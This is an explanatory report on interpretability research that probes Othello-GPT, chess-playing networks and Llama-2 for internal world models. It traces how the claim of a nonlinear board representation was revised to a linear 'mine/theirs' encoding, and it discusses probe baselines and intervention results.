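# World-model claims from probes of Othello-GPT and language models, and how they were revised

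## The game, the models and the probes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers disagree about whether such a network also learns a model of the world the text describes. For about a decade, they have had a simple tool for studying this question. They run the network on many inputs, save the lists of numbers it computes along the way (its activations), and train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether the activations contain information about a chosen property.

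Two experiments with probes did much to bring the phrase "world model" into this debate. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on move lists from the board game Othello and recovered the positions of the discs from its activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recovered the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from Llama-2, a family of language models. Later work revised both conclusions. It found that the Othello network represents the board more simply than Li and colleagues had thought, with discs encoded as the mover's or the opponent's instead of black or white, and that much of the information on places and dates can be recovered from word statistics alone. These revisions raise the question of what evidence would establish a world model.

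### Surface statistics or a model of the process

Neural networks have sometimes gotten the right answer by a shortcut. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its builders found that it tended to label a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler, because in its training data lesions photographed with rulers were more often malignant. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, cite the language model BERT, which did unexpectedly well on a test of argument comprehension but fell to chance when researchers added a version of each example with one part negated.

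Bender and Koller went further and argued that the limit is one of principle, so more training text would not remove it. They separate form, the observable marks of language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate by it. Language models train only on form. Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers and learns to predict one speaker's replies from the other's messages. The octopus can pass for a human in small talk, but when a speaker writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot give a useful answer because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

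Li and colleagues framed the question as two testable hypotheses about a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence. The first is that the network memorises "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process generating the sequences. The second is that it builds an internal representation of that process. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who holds a strong form of the second view about language models. He argues that text is a projection of the world, so a network that predicts text well is learning a world model. Mitchell also reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language researchers agreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

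The two sides do not quite contradict each other. Bender and Koller deny that form alone can connect words to things and intentions, but grant that a network's internal representations capture "certain aspects of meaning" such as the similarity of words. A network could track a game board perfectly without connecting words to things or intentions, because the board follows entirely from the list of moves. A good result on Othello therefore counts against the view that next-item training yields only shallow correlations, but it does not answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument.

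### Chess as the forerunner

The idea of using a board game came from Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. In a game the true state of the "world" is always known, and a program can check every prediction. They trained a 12-layer network on up to 200,000 chess games, each written as a list of squares, so "f1b5" means that the piece on f1 goes to b5. This notation makes it possible to test the network by giving it the opening moves of a game and then the single square f1. The square it predicts next is the destination of whatever piece stands there. If that piece is a bishop with a clear diagonal, e2 and b5 are legal destinations and g1 is not.

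The network's first choice was legal 97.7% of the time when it was trained on the full set and 74.0% when it was trained on only 15,000 games. When it was prompted with a movable piece other than the one the player had moved, the fully trained network's score fell to 91.9%. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the drop to training on real games, in which players favour sensible moves over merely legal ones. In a second test, the network had to say where a given type of piece stood, and it scored between 99.6% and 100%. That test only works on networks that saw occasional piece letters during training, so it is weaker evidence of what networks can learn from bare move lists.

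Toshniwal and colleagues deliberately avoided probes, partly because a probe's complexity can affect the conclusions. They could therefore show that the network behaved as if it tracked the board, but not what inside it did the tracking. Li and colleagues then took up that question. Researchers still use chess as well. For the benchmark *Chess-World-Model* (2026), they train networks on the complete position after every move, whereas Toshniwal and colleagues trained theirs to predict the next move.

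### Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. On each turn, a player must place a disc on an empty tile so that it outflanks at least one enemy disc, meaning that an unbroken straight line of enemy discs, in any of the eight directions, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then turns over every outflanked disc. Players pass only when they have no legal move. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

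In the sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black opens at C4 and White answers at C3. The middle of the board then goes through these positions (B is a black disc, W a white one):

```
       start           Black plays C4      White plays C3

      C D E F             C D E F             C D E F
   3  . . . .          3  . . . .          3  W . . .
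   4  . W B .          4  B B B .          4  B W B .
   5  . B W .          5  . B W .          5  . B W .
   6  . . . .          6  . . . .          6  . . . .
```

Discs in Othello can change colour, sometimes many times, whether they start on the board or are placed later. The disc on D4, which is there from the start, can go from white to black and back to white. Some discs can never change colour, such as one in a corner, because it can't lie between two others.

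This is why the game suits the purpose. The written record of the opening is just "C4, C3". To tell whether a tile is empty, one only has to check whether it appears in the list (or is one of the four central tiles). To tell its colour one needs to know who placed the disc and which later moves flipped it, and passes complicate the first of these, because a pass leaves no entry in the list. Li and colleagues make the same point mathematically: whether a tile is occupied is a linear function of the input, while its full state, black, white or empty, generally is not. (They start from the mirror image of the position above, so their four possible opening moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4.)

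### From a list of moves to activations

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on such lists. It is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile outside the centre.

Othello-GPT first looks up each move in a table that assigns every token a vector of 512 numbers. Eight layers then process these vectors in turn. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions but not later ones, and a further step transforms the result. The layer adds its output to the running vector at each position, which is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a weighted sum turns the vector at the latest position into a score for each of the 60 tiles, and these scores become probabilities for the next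 move. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position, so a game of T moves produces a grid of 8 × T activations.

The network starts with random weights and is trained only to predict the next move. An algorithm compares each prediction with the move in the record and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that move more probable. The training data include no board and no rules, not even the fact that C4 and B4 are neighbours. Llama-2 works in the same way, but its tokens are pieces of words and its vectors have 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

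Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million random legal games and another on four-fifths of a set of roughly 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for validation. In new positions, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test for memorisation, they also trained a network without any of the games that open at C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was 0.02%. This rules out rote memorisation, but the network could still have relied on a large set of rules of thumb about which moves tend to be legal after which others, so Li and colleagues used probes to look for something more.

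### Probes and their scores

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term "linear classifier probe". To build a probe for one Othello tile, a researcher feeds many partial games to the network, saves the activation at a chosen layer after each game's last move, and pairs each activation with the true state of the tile. Li and colleagues fitted the probe on 80% of the pairs and scored it on the other 20%, because a probe can memorise its training examples.

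A linear probe computes p = softmax(Wx) from an activation x. Wx consists of three weighted sums of the activation's 512 numbers, one each for black, white and empty, and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one number in an activation is 1 if fact A holds and 0 otherwise, another does the same for fact B, and the property of interest is that exactly one of the two holds. No weighted sum with a cut-off can identify those cases. A probe with a hidden layer can, but it combines the two facts itself, so its success doesn't show that the network ever combined them.

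Gurnee and Tegmark needed a probe that predicts numbers, because their targets were coordinates and dates. They ran each name through the model, took the residual stream at the name's last token, and chose the probe weights W that minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖². Here A holds the activations, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

Two scores recur in this report, accuracy and R². Accuracy is the share of correct answers, so a probe that gets 90 tiles right out of 100 has an accuracy of 90%, or an error rate of 10%. R² is the usual score for numerical predictions. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances from the average. If three cities lie at latitudes 10, 30 and 50 and the probe predicts 15, 30 and 45, then R² is 1 − 50/800, or about 0.94. Perfect predictions give 1, and a probe that always answers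 with the average gets 0.

Neither score means much without a comparison. Belinkov (2021) illustrates this in *Probing Classifiers* by asking whether a result of 87.8 is high or low. In the Othello data, a "probe" that ignores the activations and always answers "empty" is right 52.95% of the time. Probes on an untrained Othello-GPT with random weights do better still, because some information about the moves survives the random layers. Researchers also compare probe scores with those from simpler representations, such as static word vectors (one fixed vector per word, whatever the context), and with the best possible score on the task.

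*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe's own ability as well as on the representations it reads. It proposes training the same probe again on random labels, which the probe can get right only by memorising. The gap between the two scores is called selectivity, so a probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 10 points. Linear probes tended to be more selective than nonlinear ones. Belinkov also reports the contrary advice, from Pimentel and colleagues, to use the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. That advice isn't useful for Othello, because the list of moves already determines the board and a strong enough probe could work out the board from the raw list. Probes that can do little themselves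 are preferable because they better show how much of that work the network has already done.

### Two working definitions

Mitchell notes that "world model" has no single agreed definition. Li and colleagues use it to mean "understandable models of the process producing the sequences" a network trains on. Gurnee and Tegmark mean much the same, a compact and coherent model "of the generative process underlying the training data". Stricter definitions require causal structure or the ability to simulate.

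By their own descriptions, both teams probed for something less than a process. The position of the discs is a state, and the process that produces Othello games also includes the rules by which one state follows from another. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a map and a timeline are only "basic ingredients" of a "dynamic causal world model".

A successful probe also doesn't establish how a network works. Researchers train the probe on activations saved from an already trained network, and the network's own task plays no part in that training. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method and cites experiments in which probes recovered a property that was useless for the task the network had learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge care about what follows from the mere presence of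 information in a network. Decoding is therefore one of several kinds of evidence, each of which bears on a different question.

| Kind of evidence | The question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Decoding with probes | Do the activations carry the property in a form that a simple probe can read? |
| Baselines | How well can one predict the property without the network? |
| Theory | Why would word statistics contain a map or a timeline in the first place? |
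| Interventions | If researchers alter the decoded property inside the running network, does its output change to match? |
| Circuit studies | By what steps does the network compute the property and turn it into a prediction? |
| Behavioural tests | Do the network's outputs fit one consistent underlying state, including in unfamiliar cases? |
| Conceptual argument | Which of these findings, singly or together, would amount to a world model? |

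## Decoding the Othello board

Othello-GPT almost never chose an illegal move, even when a quarter of the game tree was missing from its training data, so Li and colleagues had good reason to look inside it. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a later study of the network, reports that it has 25.3 million weights, which is enough to hold either a model of the board or a very long list of rules of thumb.

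### The first probes

For every layer and every tile, Li and colleagues trained one linear and one nonlinear probe to classify the tile as black, white or empty. This labeling is the absolute encoding. They probed an untrained network, one trained on championship games, and one trained on random legal games. The table gives the percentage of tiles the probes misclassified on held-out positions.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship games | Linear, random games | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship games | Nonlinear, random games |
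|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

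The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%, and training the model on 20 million games lowered it by only five to seven percentage points compared with random weights. The nonlinear probes' error rate fell layer by layer to 1.7%.

Li and colleagues also give two inconsistent figures for a probe that always answers "empty". The main text gives 52.95% in a passage about error rates, while a footnote gives an error rate of 47%. After move t the board holds 4 + t discs, so 60 − t of its 64 tiles are empty. Over moves 1 to 59 that averages 30 tiles, or about 47%. Always answering "empty" is therefore right about 47% of the time, and 52.95% is its error rate, not its accuracy as stated above.

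Li and colleagues drew two conclusions from the table. The nonlinear probe succeeded on the trained network but failed on the untrained one, so they inferred that the trained network represents the board and that the probe was not working it out by itself from traces of the moves that survive in random layers. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, did little better on the trained network than on the untrained one, so they concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". They also used the nonlinear probes to edit the network's representation of the board as it ran, and its predicted moves changed to match, which seemed to further support the nonlinear interpretation.

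The comparison with the untrained network shows that training put something into the activations that the probe needs, but it doesn't show that this is the fully computed board state. The network might have done nearly all of the computation, with the probe doing the last step.

Li and colleagues found that probes with larger hidden layers were more accurate. They interpreted this as larger probes recovering more of the information in the network, but accuracy would also rise with size if the probe did part of the computation itself. The probes were most accurate on tiles that had been in their current state for some moves but not too many. Li and colleagues suggested that the network takes time to represent a change and later starts to lose that information.

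### A neuron that fired on every other move

Neel Nanda, who studies how trained networks compute their outputs, was suspicious of how powerful these techniques were. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes his roughly 20 hours of work on the question. He started from the view that networks usually store each feature as a direction in activation space, so that a weighted sum can read it. If that was right, Othello-GPT had to represent some simpler features linearly, and the nonlinear probe had to be combining them to distinguish black from white.

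Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was nonlinear. Nanda considered the successful edits moderate evidence for Wattenberg's view.

He didn't begin by training better probes. He looked at individual neurons, the units inside a layer that each compute one weighted sum and pass it through a nonlinear function. Some fired on every other move, on odd moves in some games and on even moves in others. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 was one of these. On odd moves it responded when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. (Nanda numbers the rows from 0.)

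Black moves on odd turns and White on even ones, so both patterns mean that D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc of the player to move. Nanda later read the neuron's input weights and found a third condition, that C0 is empty. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so the neuron detects positions where the player to move, Black or White, can legally play C0 by outflanking the disc on D1.

Nanda then trained one linear probe on odd moves only and another on even moves only, still using the labels black, white and empty. Each was nearly perfect, so a linear probe could read the seemingly nonlinear board once he separated the two players' turns. Each probe also worked fairly well on the other's moves if he swapped black and white in its answers, and the two probes' directions were nearly opposite.

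### The relative encoding

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the two probes with one. They used the relative encoding, which labels each tile mine, theirs or empty from the perspective of the player to move. They tested their probes on 1,000 held-out games. The table gives the percentage of tiles that each kind of probe got right, using the paper's layer numbering.

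| Layer | Linear, absolute | Nonlinear, absolute | Linear, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the relative labels, a linear probe was more accurate than the nonlinear one. Nanda and colleagues used the network that Li and colleagues had trained, so only the probe and its labels had changed.

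The layer numbers in the table's relative and absolute columns seem to be off by one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports 90.8% with relative labels after the first layer of a separately trained 8-layer network, which matches layer 0 in the relative column. The absolute columns match other teams' first-layer scores only at layer 1, so layer 0 in those columns probably refers to the activations before any layer has run. Comparing scores within a row therefore favors the relative probe by giving it an extra layer. Comparing the best scores in each column (75.0%, 98.7% and 99.6%) is fairer and leads to the same conclusion.

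Nanda and colleagues also report that a probe on an untrained network scores between 34% and 37%. This is below the 47% from always answering "empty" and far below the 71% to 73% that Li and colleagues found for linear probes on random weights. A trained probe should do at least as well as a constant answer, so Nanda and colleagues probably computed those scores in some other way, and Li's figures are the better baseline. Nanda's other baseline, which picks the most common state for each tile at each move number, scores 61.8% and looks sound.

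Hazineh and colleagues replicated the main result. With absolute labels, their linear probes were between 74.9% and 75.8% accurate at every layer. With relative labels, accuracy rose from 90.8% after layer 1 to 99.5% after layer 6 and stayed there. An accuracy of 75% means about 16 wrong tiles out of 64, and 99.5% means about one wrong tile in every three boards.

### Why the labels matter so much

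Changing the names of the labels looks like bookkeeping, so it is worth working out why it moves the score by 25 points.

Take a tile with a disc on it. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Write c for the disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white. Then c = m × p, which gives four cases:

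| Player to move | Disc | m | p | c = m × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | theirs | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mine | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | theirs | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose that the activation contains m and p, each along its own direction, and nothing else about the colour. On an occupied tile, a linear probe's choice between black and white depends on the sign of one weighted sum, a·m + b·p + k. To get both black cases right it needs

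a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0.

Adding these gives k > 0. To get both white cases right it needs

a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0.

Adding these gives k < 0, which contradicts the earlier condition on k, so no linear probe can get all four cases right. If the four cases are equally common, neither m nor p is correlated with the colour. Any weight that helps on Black's turns does equal harm on White's turns, so training pushes both weights to zero and the probe does no better than chance.

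This also explains Nanda's two separate probes. On Black's turns p is always +1, so the colour equals m and a linear probe can read it. On White's turns p is always −1, so the colour equals −m and the best probe is the same direction with its sign reversed.

A nonlinear probe has no trouble, because it can multiply. For numbers that are either +1 or −1, m × p is the same as |m + p| − 1, and a hidden layer can compute this with two units per tile:

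ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1.

Nanda guessed that Li's nonlinear probes read "this disc is mine" and "White is to move" from the activations and combined the two to get the disc's colour. If so, the old worry about nonlinear probes was partly right, because the probes were computing the colours themselves, though from these simpler features and not from the list of moves.

The argument also predicts a score for the linear probe on absolute labels. If the probe identifies the occupied tiles but does no better than chance on their colours, it gets all the empty tiles right and half of the rest. With 47% of tiles empty, and assuming that the two colours are equally common on every tile, that is 47 + 53/2, or about 73%. This is just under the 75% that Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues found, and it almost exactly matches the 73.3% that Li and colleagues got from the first layer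 of an untrained network. The two-point gap between 73% and 75% need not mean that the network tracks colours, since a disc's colour is partly predictable from who placed it. Garg (2026) warns more generally in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe can score well on information that was already plain in the input.

The best linear probe in Li's original table was right 79.6% of the time, four or five points above the later results for the same labels, and it is unclear why. Still, if all its mistakes were about colour, it correctly identified the colour of only about six discs in ten. The relative probe, with 99.6% accuracy, gets about 99 in 100 right.

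### What the revision overturned

The revision overturned Li and colleagues' claim that the network stores the board in a form only a nonlinear probe can read. They had found that a linear probe failed on their labels and inferred that the board had no simple linear form. This does not follow, because a failed linear probe shows only that the property the researcher chose is not linearly readable, and a closely related property may still be.

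The claim that the trained network represents the state of the board held up. Li's nonlinear probes had recovered the correct board, and Nanda and colleagues say their results do not contradict the earlier ones. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* still cautions that in the original experiment the probe, rather than the model, may have computed the board. The later evidence is stronger because a probe limited to weighted sums is much less able to do that. Editing the board representation also still worked and became simpler, since Nanda and colleagues could do it by adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer. They also found a linear representation of which discs the last move had flipped.

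Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". Labelling discs black or white is of little use to a network that predicts moves for both players, though it seemed sensible to human researchers. If every disc on a board changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's, so one set of rules stated in terms of "mine" and "theirs" covers both players.

They also point out that "linear" depends on the description one starts from. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and researchers find a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between them. They could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. If researchers may redefine the property until a linear probe works, "linearly represented" means very little. I think this worry is real in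 general but weak for Othello. The relative labels are no more complicated than the absolute ones, the symmetry of the game gives a reason to expect them, and Nanda found them by looking at a neuron before he trained a probe on them.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later tested whether the network keeps just one copy of the board. It trained relative probes on the residual stream after layer 5, using 50,000 games, and reached 99.4%. For each tile, it then removed the two directions the probe relied on from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33%, which the study treats as chance and as proof that the representation is unique. Always answering "empty" would score higher than 33% in ordinary accuracy, so the study may have weighted the three tile states equally. Either way, the experiment rules out a second linear copy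 at that layer but does not test for a nonlinear one.

A further result concerns how the directions for different tiles relate to each other. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 of them, three for each of 64 tiles, and nothing in the method connects one tile's directions to another's. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has to build all 192 from shared parts. It learns one vector r for each tile and one vector f for each state (mine, theirs or empty), and a linear map that turns the activation into a small table of numbers, B. The score for tile s being in state c is then

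rₛᵀ B f_c.

For any given tile and state, this is still a weighted sum of the activation, so the probe remains linear in its input. The sharing only limits which weighted sums the probe can use. It still reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probe. The vectors for the states need just two dimensions, one that separates empty from occupied and one that separates mine from theirs.

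Lee and colleagues suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer underlying structure, because the ordinary probes' directions can be rebuilt almost exactly from the parts of the new probe. The largest version has 64 dimensions for 64 tiles and can represent any arrangement of them, so its close match is not very surprising. The smaller version is more informative, although it reads the board from only slightly fewer dimensions than separate probes would use (112 instead of 128). It does show that the network uses the same scheme of "which tile" and "which state" across most of the board.

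### Why a linear code might emerge

Nanda and colleagues suggest one reason why Othello-GPT stores information linearly even though nobody trained it to, and leave a full explanation to future work. Each neuron in a transformer starts by taking a weighted sum of the residual stream. If features are directions in that stream, each neuron can use its weights to pick out the few it needs without extra computation.

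Neuron 1393 can detect that C0 is a legal move by checking three conditions: C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, and E2 is mine. Suppose each condition is represented by a number that is 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise. The sum of the three numbers exceeds 2.5 only when all three conditions hold, so one neuron with one threshold is enough. If the network stored colours as black and white, the neuron would have to respond to two different patterns depending on whose turn it was. No single weighted sum with a threshold can do that, for the same reason that the linear probe could not, so the network would need extra neurons for every such pattern. The relative code therefore requires fewer neurons, and its linear form lets a neuron use it through a weighted sum.

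On this account, the board is represented linearly because of how the network's later layers read the residual stream. This doesn't guarantee that every feature will be linear. Nanda estimates that the board still takes up two dimensions per tile, or 128 of the 512 available, which he considers a large share. He expects a network to represent the full board only where that helps enough with predicting the next token. The network trained on championship games seems to support him. Its nonlinear probes never got below 9.4% error, and its board looks much worse than that of the network trained on random games. But the championship network also saw far fewer games, so its worse board may instead come from having less training data.

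### Smaller networks and larger ones

Linear probes can decode the board even from a very small network. Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. The smallest had one layer and one attention head (the unit that gathers information from earlier positions), and about 95% of its predicted moves were legal. Probes on the first layer scored about the same whether the network had one, four or eight layers in total, which implies an accuracy of around 90% for the one-layer network.

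By the same arithmetic as before, that figure means that the probe got the colour of about one disc in six wrong, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Editing the board steered the moves of a network with four layers and one head, but not those of a one-layer network. A network can therefore represent the board linearly without visibly using it, which is an Othello example of the general limitation that Belinkov describes.

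Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. They wanted evidence that did not depend on probes, which they argue can pick up spurious correlations. They also argue that probes miss properties such as the spatial relations between tiles, because probes do not show how information is arranged across the whole model.

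Yuan and Søgaard first trained all seven models on Li's game records. Every model had an error rate below 0.1% on the next move after training on the full set of random games, compared with 24% to 38% after training on only 20,000 of them. Prior training on ordinary language did not help, and at 20,000 games it made six of the seven models worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, even after training on the full set.

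Yuan and Søgaard compared pairs of models by taking the vectors that each produced at its last layer for the same positions and fitting a linear map from one set to the other. They then measured how closely the mapped vectors matched their targets in direction, with 100% for a perfect match. The scores ranged from 69% to 97%. In one version, the map was fitted without information about which vectors belonged to the same position. They conclude that models with quite different designs converge on similar representations of the game, and they call this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the probing studies had provided.

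The worry about spatial relations is fair, but Lee's shared probe seems to answer it better than the comparison of last-layer vectors does. When Lee and colleagues plotted the probe's tile vectors, the rows and columns of the board were visible in their arrangement. The six models in the comparison were trained on only 20,000 games and played an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time on random games, so whatever they share isn't an accurate board. Their last-layer vectors might also line up because the models predict similar next moves or because they keep track of how many moves have passed. The comparison also never decodes a board, so it can't show that any particular tile is represented correctly.

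### Chess, with human games

Othello-GPT's best results came from training on random games, which are unlike the games humans play. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether a network can also learn a robust board representation from human games. He suspected that the Othello network trained on championship games had done poorly because it had too little data. Many more human games are available for chess, so he trained on 16 million from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello set.

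His networks read games as plain text, one character at a time, in standard chess notation (such as 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3). One had 8 layers and the other 16, and each activation in both had 512 numbers. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which is roughly as strong as a club player rated 1300. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying memorized games.

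Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each chess square into one of 13 states (blank, or one of six piece types in either color). The best probe was 99.6% accurate on the 16-layer network and 99.1% accurate on the 8-layer network. Accuracy was about 75% even on untrained networks, probably because many squares are blank or still hold their starting piece.

He says he followed the mine-and-theirs finding, but his experiment doesn't test it. He trained one group of probes on White's moves and another on Black's. Within each group, "my pawn" and "white pawn" (or "black pawn") are the same thing, so p in the algebra above is fixed and either encoding would give the same score. His result shows that the chess board is linearly readable once one knows whose turn it is. Testing whether the network itself stores pieces as mine and theirs would require a single probe for both sides.

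He then tested whether the networks use this board. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream, leaving the text of the game unchanged. He sampled five moves from the altered network and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece.

| Legal moves (%) | On the original board | On the board without the piece |
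|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, piece deleted | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, piece deleted | 81.8 | 90.4 |

The rise from about 41% to about 92% is large, but the starting point was low partly because Karvonen deleted pieces that the network was about to move, and the unedited network kept producing moves for them. An edit that only made the network less likely to move the deleted piece would already have raised the score a lot. The first column is better evidence, because it shows that the network was treating the piece's square as empty. After the edit, the 16-layer network made more moves that were legal on the altered board than on the real one. At least 6.6% of its moves must therefore have been legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving onto the square it had left.

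The edits were imperfect. In Karvonen's example, deleting one pawn made the network's record of the other pawns less distinct. Editing a single layer could work nearly as well as editing several, but the success rate depended heavily on the layer, from 85.5% at the best layer of the smaller network to only 7.7% at the first. When he tuned the strength of the edit separately for each move, he could get legal moves about 98% of the time. That figure estimates the upper limit, since it involves trying many strengths and keeping one that works.

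Karvonen also looked for information about the players' skill, which random games can't contain. Lichess records each player's Elo, a rating of playing strength. He trained a linear probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, from positions between turns 25 and 35. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network and 69.3% on an untrained copy. So the probe can recover a good deal of this information from an untrained network, but much more from the trained one.

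To test whether the network uses this estimate, he averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. In games from the normal starting position, adding this "skill vector" to the activations raised the network's win rate against Stockfish only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. When each game began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

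Karvonen suggests that the network, which is trained to continue games as their players would, treats a random opening as a sign of weak players and plays accordingly. His skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. The network's input text doesn't include the players' ratings, but it learned to infer their skill because that helps predict their next moves.

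## Decoding places and dates from language models

In Othello and chess, the list of moves determines the board, so a network can compute the board from the moves alone. The letters of "Caracas" do not give the city's latitude, so if a language model's activations on that name contain it, most of the information must come from the training text. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for such information using places at three scales and dates over three spans of time.

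### Six lists of names

| Dataset | Entries | The probe predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | St. Peter's Basilica |
| United States places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | Fenway Park |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | Cleopatra |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody |
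| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | *New York Times* headlines of the 2010s |

The lists are not neutral samples. The world places come from English Wikipedia pages with at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, so English-speaking countries are over-represented, and the list includes far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, and Gurnee and Tegmark kept the 350 most famous from each decade, using a rough proxy for fame.

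Gurnee and Tegmark made other choices to keep the probe from using shortcuts. The probe reads the activation at the last token of each name, so for "Dallas County, Iowa" it would have read the activation at the state's name. They rewrote such entries as "Iowa's Dallas County". They also kept all works by the same artist together in either the training or the test data, and did the same for New York buildings in the same complex, such as a university.

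They ran the names through the three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) and through smaller models from the Pythia family. For each layer they then fitted the penalised regression given earlier, known as ridge regression. With A, Y and λ as before, its solution is

Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY.

Ŵ has one weight for each pair of activation entry and target, so in the 7B model it has 4,096 weights for latitude and 4,096 for longitude. Multiplying a new activation by Ŵ gives the prediction. Without the penalty, a probe with this many weights could fit chance patterns in the training names.

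### The scores

The table gives R² on held-out names for linear probes on the three Llama-2 models, at a layer 60% of the way through each network.

| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
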